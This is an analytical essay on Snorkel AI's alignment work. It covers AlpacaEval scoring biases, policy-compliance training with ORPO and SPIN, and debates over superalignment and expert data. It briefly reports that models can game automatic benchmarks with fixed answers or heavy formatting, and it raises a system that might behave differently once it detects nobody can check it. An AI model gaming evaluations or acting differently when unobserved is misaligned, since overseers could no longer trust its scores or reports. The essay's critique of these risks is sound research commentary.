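The length-controlled score relies on the same narrow test as the raw one. Dubois and colleagues tested the correction only on AlpacaEval's simple English instructions, with one prompt for the judge. When they tried Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large as judges, both ranked five models in the same order as GPT-4 Turbo had, but the scores differed a lot. Mistral Large received 32.7 from GPT-4 Turbo, 28.2 from Claude 3 Opus and 45.5 from itself.

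In *S-SPPO*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found a similar instability when they retested the final SPPO model with a different GPT-4 judge and newly written answers. Its length-controlled win rate rose from 28.53 to 34.90, a change about two-thirds the size of Snorkel's corrected gain. Comparing scores from different papers therefore tells us little unless the set-ups match.

The correction also ignores formatting, another source of points. In *From Lists to Emojis* (2025), Zhang, Xiong and colleagues looked at AlpacaEval verdicts on 258 models and found bold text in 43 per cent of the preferred answers but only 17 per cent of the others. Better models might simply use more bold text, so they also removed the bold from answers that had it and changed nothing else. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the bold version 89.5 per cent of the time, counting ties as half. It is unknown how much of Snorkel's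 remaining 9.3 points comes from formatting.

The same experiments suggest a risk in programmatic alignment. Zhang and colleagues added data favouring lists, 0.7 per cent of the total, to a reward model's training set, and the model's preference for lists rose from 51 to 77.5 per cent. They then trained a language model with DPO, choosing the pairs as Snorkel had, and found that biased reward models made it use more lists and bold text. One of Tran's sample rules was to prefer answers laid out as lists. A company may well want lists, but if its experts use such a rule as a proxy for clarity, the language model may learn to write lists without writing more clearly.

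People can game automatic benchmarks in ways far more extreme than adding bullet points. In October 2024 Xiaosen Zheng and colleagues showed that even fixed answers that ignore the question can achieve high win rates on benchmarks like AlpacaEval. This shows that a high score is weak evidence when we know nothing about how a model produced it, though it doesn't cast suspicion on Snorkel's ordinary answers.

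The case for AlpacaEval rests mainly on its agreement with Chatbot Arena, so it depends on how well the Arena measures model quality. Dubois and colleagues called the Arena only a "silver standard" and suspected that internet users pay more attention to surface features than to factual accuracy. LMSYS (2024), which runs the Arena, partly addressed this problem in August 2024 by introducing a version of its ranking that corrects for length, headers, bold text and lists, using much the same kind of regression as AlpacaEval. The 0.98 correlation dates from before that change. Zhang and colleagues found in 2025 that Arena voters, like GPT-4, favoured bold text and lists, though usually less strongly, and argued that models could exploit this preference to rank higher. Some of the agreement between the two leaderboards may therefore come from shared formatting preferences.

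Researchers still use both the benchmark and Snorkel's model. In a paper presented at a leading machine-learning conference in 2026, Chen and colleagues call the model "widely-used" and include it as a baseline, repeating Wu and colleagues' figures. They also found that PairRM often rates one answer as almost certainly better than another that means nearly the same thing. This fault can affect Snorkel's recipe, because DPO treats every pair as a clear choice, however small the difference between the answers.

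Chen and colleagues' best model has 8 billion parameters and reached a raw win rate of 52.19%, so by this measure it beats GPT-4 Turbo. The official leaderboard's latest published version dates from 27 December 2024, according to Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?*, and includes none of the leading models of 2026. AlpacaEval is now used mostly in papers like these, to compare ways of training the same small model.

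## From 2024 to 2026: company policies, expert data and Ratner's later views

Four months after the AlpacaEval result, Snorkel published results for chatbots trained on company policies. Ratner and five colleagues wrote the article, *Walking safely before building flying saucer seatbelts*, which Snorkel AI's index of posts, *Alignment*, dates to 20 May 2024. They called the task "enterprise alignment", meaning that a language model should follow one organisation's policies and objectives. The January demonstration had relied on a general-purpose judge, while the new work started from rules that a particular company might have, such as one that bars a financial analyst from sharing information with only some clients.

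Fred Sala, Snorkel's chief scientist and one of the signatories, explained the difficulty a month later in Snorkel AI's *AI alignment made simple* (2024). Company policies change often, and each change may force a team to start labelling again from scratch. A company's own privacy rules may also bar it from sending the work to outside annotators.

### From policies to training data

In January, Snorkel AI described a plan to use experts' rules to train a reward model, which would rank the language model's answers. In May, it put the experts' knowledge into the training requests instead. For each policy, it wrote templates that generated acceptable and unacceptable requests, along with justifications for the model to learn from. It then used a taxonomy, a structured list of categories, to make the requests more varied.

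A template for the disclosure rule might be "Tell [client] about [event] before we announce it". Ten clients and twenty events would give 200 requests that the chatbot should refuse, and a similar template about public events would give 200 that it should answer. With a taxonomy of client types and topics, the team could spot missing cases, such as a request to hint at the news without stating it. If the bank changes its policy, it can edit the templates and regenerate the data.

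Snorkel trained the models with a combination of two published methods, ORPO and SPIN. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, found that when they fine-tuned a small model on chosen answers alone, it also became more likely to write the rejected ones. They therefore added a penalty to ordinary fine-tuning:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = -\ln P(y_w) - \lambda \ln \sigma\left(\ln \frac{\text{odds}(y_w)}{\text{odds}(y_l)}\right), \qquad \text{odds}(y) = \frac{P(y)}{1-P(y)}$$

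As in DPO, *y*<sub>w</sub> is the chosen answer and *y*<sub>l</sub> the rejected one. *P* is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigns to an answer's tokens, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. If *P* is 0.5 for the chosen answer and 0.4 for the rejected one, the penalty before weighting is 0.51. It drops to 0.22 if training lowers the rejected answer's *P* to 0.2. Unlike DPO, ORPO needs no frozen reference model.

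*Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) describes SPIN, a method that starts with prompts that already have good reference answers. The model writes its own answers to the prompts, and training teaches it to prefer the reference answers, with its own serving as the rejected ones. The newly trained model then answers the prompts again, and the process repeats.

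Snorkel didn't explain how it combined SPIN and ORPO. The simplest way would be to take the pairs from SPIN and train on them with ORPO's loss. This would fix a weakness of the January recipe, which chose the best of five answers even when none of them complied with policy. But the model would also learn to imitate its reference answers, so if someone misread a policy when writing a template, the model would be trained to repeat the mistake.

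### The three tests

Snorkel AI tried the method on three tasks and reported that each needed less than five hours of data development.

| Task | What Snorkel measured | Gain (points) | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial adviser chatbot | Proper responses to non-compliant requests | 20.7 | 99% |
| Car insurance claims assistant | Invalid claims rejected | 12.3 | 98% |
| Healthcare chatbot | "Assessment of policy adherence" | Nearly 20 | Not given |

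These would be large improvements, cutting the financial chatbot's failure rate from about 22 per cent to 1 per cent and the claims assistant's from about 14 to 2. But Snorkel left out most of the information needed to judge them.

Snorkel gave no sample sizes. If the financial test had 100 requests and the chatbot handled 99 properly, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 94.5 per cent. With 1,000 requests and the same score, the range would be about 98.2 to 99.5 per cent. Snorkel also didn't say where the test requests came from. If the same templates generated the training and test data, the chatbot may have learned the templates' phrasing and might do worse with real customers.

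The comparison is just as hard to interpret. Snorkel compared the financial chatbot with an unnamed "off-the-shelf solution" and didn't say whether that system had the policy in its prompt. A general model is unlikely to follow a company rule it hasn't been given, so some of the 20.7 points may come from telling the model the rule.

A chatbot that refused every request would also turn down every improper one. Snorkel addressed this problem for the claims assistant by reporting "virtually no impact on valid claims", but gave no such result for the financial chatbot. The healthcare figure may not measure the chatbot's own compliance, since the wording could equally describe a model that judges whether conversations followed the policy.

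Snorkel called its approach more accurate than manual annotation but reported no model trained on hand-labelled data. Its contrast between several hours and "months of manual work" isn't a controlled comparison either. The article links to the papers on ORPO, SPIN and data programming, but not to any data, code or technical report for the three tests. Sala's June post added no results.

### Tests by other researchers

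A company could skip the training and put its policies in the prompt. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Policy*, tested this with nine language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They generated 882 policy rules for 30 imaginary companies and gave each model a company's rules as instructions. Another model then checked each answer against a list of what it had to include and leave out.

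For five of the models, Liu and colleagues also split complicated requests into simpler ones that each involved a single rule. The models mishandled 2.4 to 4.2 per cent of the simple requests. The test differed from Snorkel's, but the results suggest that general models can now come fairly close to 99 per cent compliance on simple cases without extra training.

The same five models got 15.9 to 49.3 per cent of the complicated requests wrong. Suppose a customer with diabetes asks a food company's chatbot which lunch to order. One policy allows product descriptions and another forbids personal medical advice, so the chatbot should describe the lunches without recommending one for diabetes. In a sample of 1,000 cases from working chatbots, 47.6 per cent involved more than one policy, and errors were about three times as common in these cases as in the others. The error rates in the main test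 are probably higher than ordinary users would see, because Liu and colleagues designed the requests to expose failures.

Snorkel's tests may have missed this problem. Its templates were specific to a policy and sorted requests into acceptable and unacceptable, but part of the lunch request is acceptable and part is not. A chatbot could handle 99 per cent of clear-cut requests properly and still fail often where policies overlap. Liu and colleagues didn't fine-tune any models, so training data built by experts might still help with these cases.

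Deciding whether a request breaks a policy is also difficult in itself. In *Policy Compliance of User Requests in Natural Language for AI Systems*, Cisneros-Velarde (2026) built a benchmark of annotated requests based on uses in the technology industry and found the task challenging for several models using different methods.

There is better evidence that experts' preferences can improve a model in one narrow field. In *Improving Generative AI Student Feedback* (2025), Woodrow, Koyejo and Piech collected preferences from teaching assistants on a Stanford probability course. While grading, they saw two AI-written comments on each student's work and could choose one, edit one or write their own. Choosing a comment unchanged produced one preference pair, while an edited or new comment produced two because it counted as better than both suggestions.

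After each assignment, the researchers used DPO to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on an average of 1,408 examples. Ten current or former course staff then compared its comments with GPT-4o's without knowing which model had written which. They preferred the Llama model's comments 56.8 per cent of the time and GPT-4o's 40.2 per cent, and found neither suitable in the remaining cases. They described the Llama model's comments as more specific and useful, though sometimes too wordy.

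GPT-4o helped the small model by first identifying what was right or wrong in the student's work. In the last round, the assistants wrote their own comments 58.7 per cent of the time, chose the small model's 27.5 per cent of the time and chose GPT-4o's 13.8 per cent.

Woodrow and colleagues' results support Ratner's view that specialists' preferences are worth training on, but weaken his case for automating the labelling. The assistants produced enough preference pairs by hand while doing work they had to do anyway. A bank could collect pairs the same way where employees already review draft replies to customers. It would still need another source of data for rare violations, where templates look more useful.

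### Superalignment and weak supervision

Ratner and his co-authors also argued that fixing company chatbots, which were already giving inaccurate and non-compliant answers, was more pressing than "superalignment". This term means ensuring that future AI systems more capable than people act in line with human ethics and goals. They considered superalignment a worthy aim, but compared working on it to designing seatbelts for flying saucers while ordinary cars still needed to be safer. They argued that fixing the chatbots would lead step by step towards superalignment.

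The first half of the argument is good advice for a bank about to launch a chatbot. It is less convincing as advice to researchers, who have to start work on future systems before those systems exist. Banks and research laboratories can also work on the two problems at the same time.

The second half relies partly on a connection to weak-to-strong generalization, in which a strong model learns from a weaker supervisor and outperforms it. Burns and colleagues studied this in 2023 by training stronger language models on labels from weaker ones. Snorkel AI said it had worked on the subject since 2015 and cited its founders' paper on data programming.

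A model trained on labels from crude rules can outperform the rules themselves. For example, a rule that searches for "insider information" would miss a trader who writes "you didn't hear this from me", but the trained model may learn to flag that message.

But an expert can read that message and tell whether the model is right. *Research Superalignment Should Advance Now with Alternating Competence and Conformity Optimization* (2025) gives the example of a mediocre mathematician overseeing an AI that produces a supposed new proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The mathematician has no correct proof to compare it with and can't foresee the risks. A compliance officer who compares an answer with a written policy has a much easier job. A high score on the officer's tests doesn't show how a system would behave if it detected that nobody could check its answers.

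Mathematics is a fairly easy case, because other people can check a proof step by step. They can't do that with advice whose consequences will take years to appear.

Data programming's statistical method fails when all the rules share a blind spot. Human supervisors of a superhuman system might well share blind spots, and no expert could supply the correct labels that would reveal them.

Ratner's best reply would be that company tasks are a good place to practise. Researchers could train a strong model using only crude rules, keep the experts' correct labels hidden from it, and then use those labels to measure how far it outperformed the rules. This requires tasks that people can check, and companies have plenty of them. Researchers could learn a lot from such experiments about learning from poor supervision, but little about whether a model would deceive its supervisors. Snorkel's three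 tests weren't experiments of this kind, because they measured compliance with known policies and didn't compare the trained models with the supervision they had received.

### From software to expert data

A year after the article, Ratner still thought that general AI was not enough for companies. His focus was now on agents, AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps. In May 2025, he said in Pulse 2.0's *Snorkel AI* that specialised agents "aren't ready for production in most settings" and that companies needed data and expertise from their own fields to change that. Snorkel had just launched a service supplying data made by outside experts. "Labeling is only one part of the loop," he said in AIM Research's *Snorkel AI Bet on Expert Data, But Can They Keep Up?*.

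During 2025 Snorkel AI changed its main business from selling labelling software to supplying finished datasets, according to Deutscher (2026), in *Training data provider Snorkel AI raises $350M at $3.5B valuation*. It now relies on tens of thousands of human experts to create tasks for reinforcement learning. It also supplies simulated workplaces where models can practise, and rubrics, which are lists of grading criteria that can run to several pages. When two reviewers score the same answer differently, Snorkel treats this as a sign that the rubric may need fixing. In September 2026 it raised $350 million at a $3.5 billion valuation, and Deutscher reports that it plans to spend some of the money on AI safety.

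In *Every AI Agent Has an Evaluation Gap*, an April 2026 podcast interview with Bronsdon (2026), Ratner mainly argued that people have become better at building AI agents than at measuring what they can do. He said agents are hard to test because of the amount of material they have to take into account, the number of steps they take, and the complexity of what they produce.

Ratner contrasted multiple-choice questions, which need only an answer key, with a 30-page legal report with 50 citations, which even people find hard to check. Snorkel worked with Harvey, a company that makes AI for lawyers, on a benchmark of such legal research, in which a single task might take a person 5 to 15 hours. Testing an agent on this kind of work requires the task, the tools and documents the agent would use, a detailed rubric, and someone or something to apply it. Ratner therefore rejects the idea that training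 environments have replaced data, and argues that a supplier should design the two together.

Ratner has a commercial reason to say that measurement lags behind, because Snorkel sells evaluation data. But Liu and colleagues' results support his claim, because testing one policy at a time missed most of the failures they found. The same criticism applies to Snorkel's own 2024 tests.

The company now funds public benchmarks. It first committed $3 million, and had raised that to $30 million by November 2026. It also publishes its own tests of new models. Sobel (2026), in *Fable 5.2 vs Fable 5.1*, reports that Anthropic's newer model solved 71 per cent of difficult coding tasks at the first attempt, against 53 per cent for the older one. There were only 26 tasks, so the difference is about five tasks.

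Ratner still holds much of his 2024 view. He thinks specialised data is the best way to change a model's behaviour, and that clicking thumbs up or down on chatbot answers produces data of little value. A rubric also works somewhat like a set of labelling functions, because an expert writes the criteria once and reviewers or software then apply them to many answers.

Ratner remains sceptical of fully automatic data. In the interview, published by Chain of Thought, he compared a model that generates its own training data to a student who tries to write a curriculum on a subject he knows nothing about. He made an exception for cases such as distillation, in which a larger model trains a smaller one. His criticism does not apply to either of the 2024 methods, because both used information from outside the model. The January model learned from its own answers, but PairRM ranked them using information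 from earlier human judgements. The May templates brought in company policies.

The amount of human work has changed greatly. In 2024 Snorkel said a company's own experts could do the job in a few hours with its software. Now it recruits the experts itself, and Ratner says 40 to 50 per cent of the time spent on each item goes into review and quality control, "which is basically labeling". Software speeds up that work, but he no longer presents it as a way to avoid most of it. The tasks are now much harder than spotting an improper request, so the change doesn't show that the 2024 method failed on simpler ones.

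Snorkel's customers have changed too. In 2023, Ratner's slogan was that companies wanted "GPT-You" more than GPT-4. Snorkel still builds specialised agents for companies and government agencies, but OpenAI's *Snorkel AI* describes the company as adapting OpenAI's models for them. Ratner says Snorkel also works with nearly all the leading AI laboratories. Expert data sold to those laboratories can make general models better at law or finance, which leaves less for each company to add. The models still lack a bank's private policies, but for simple requests the bank may only need to put those policies in the prompt.
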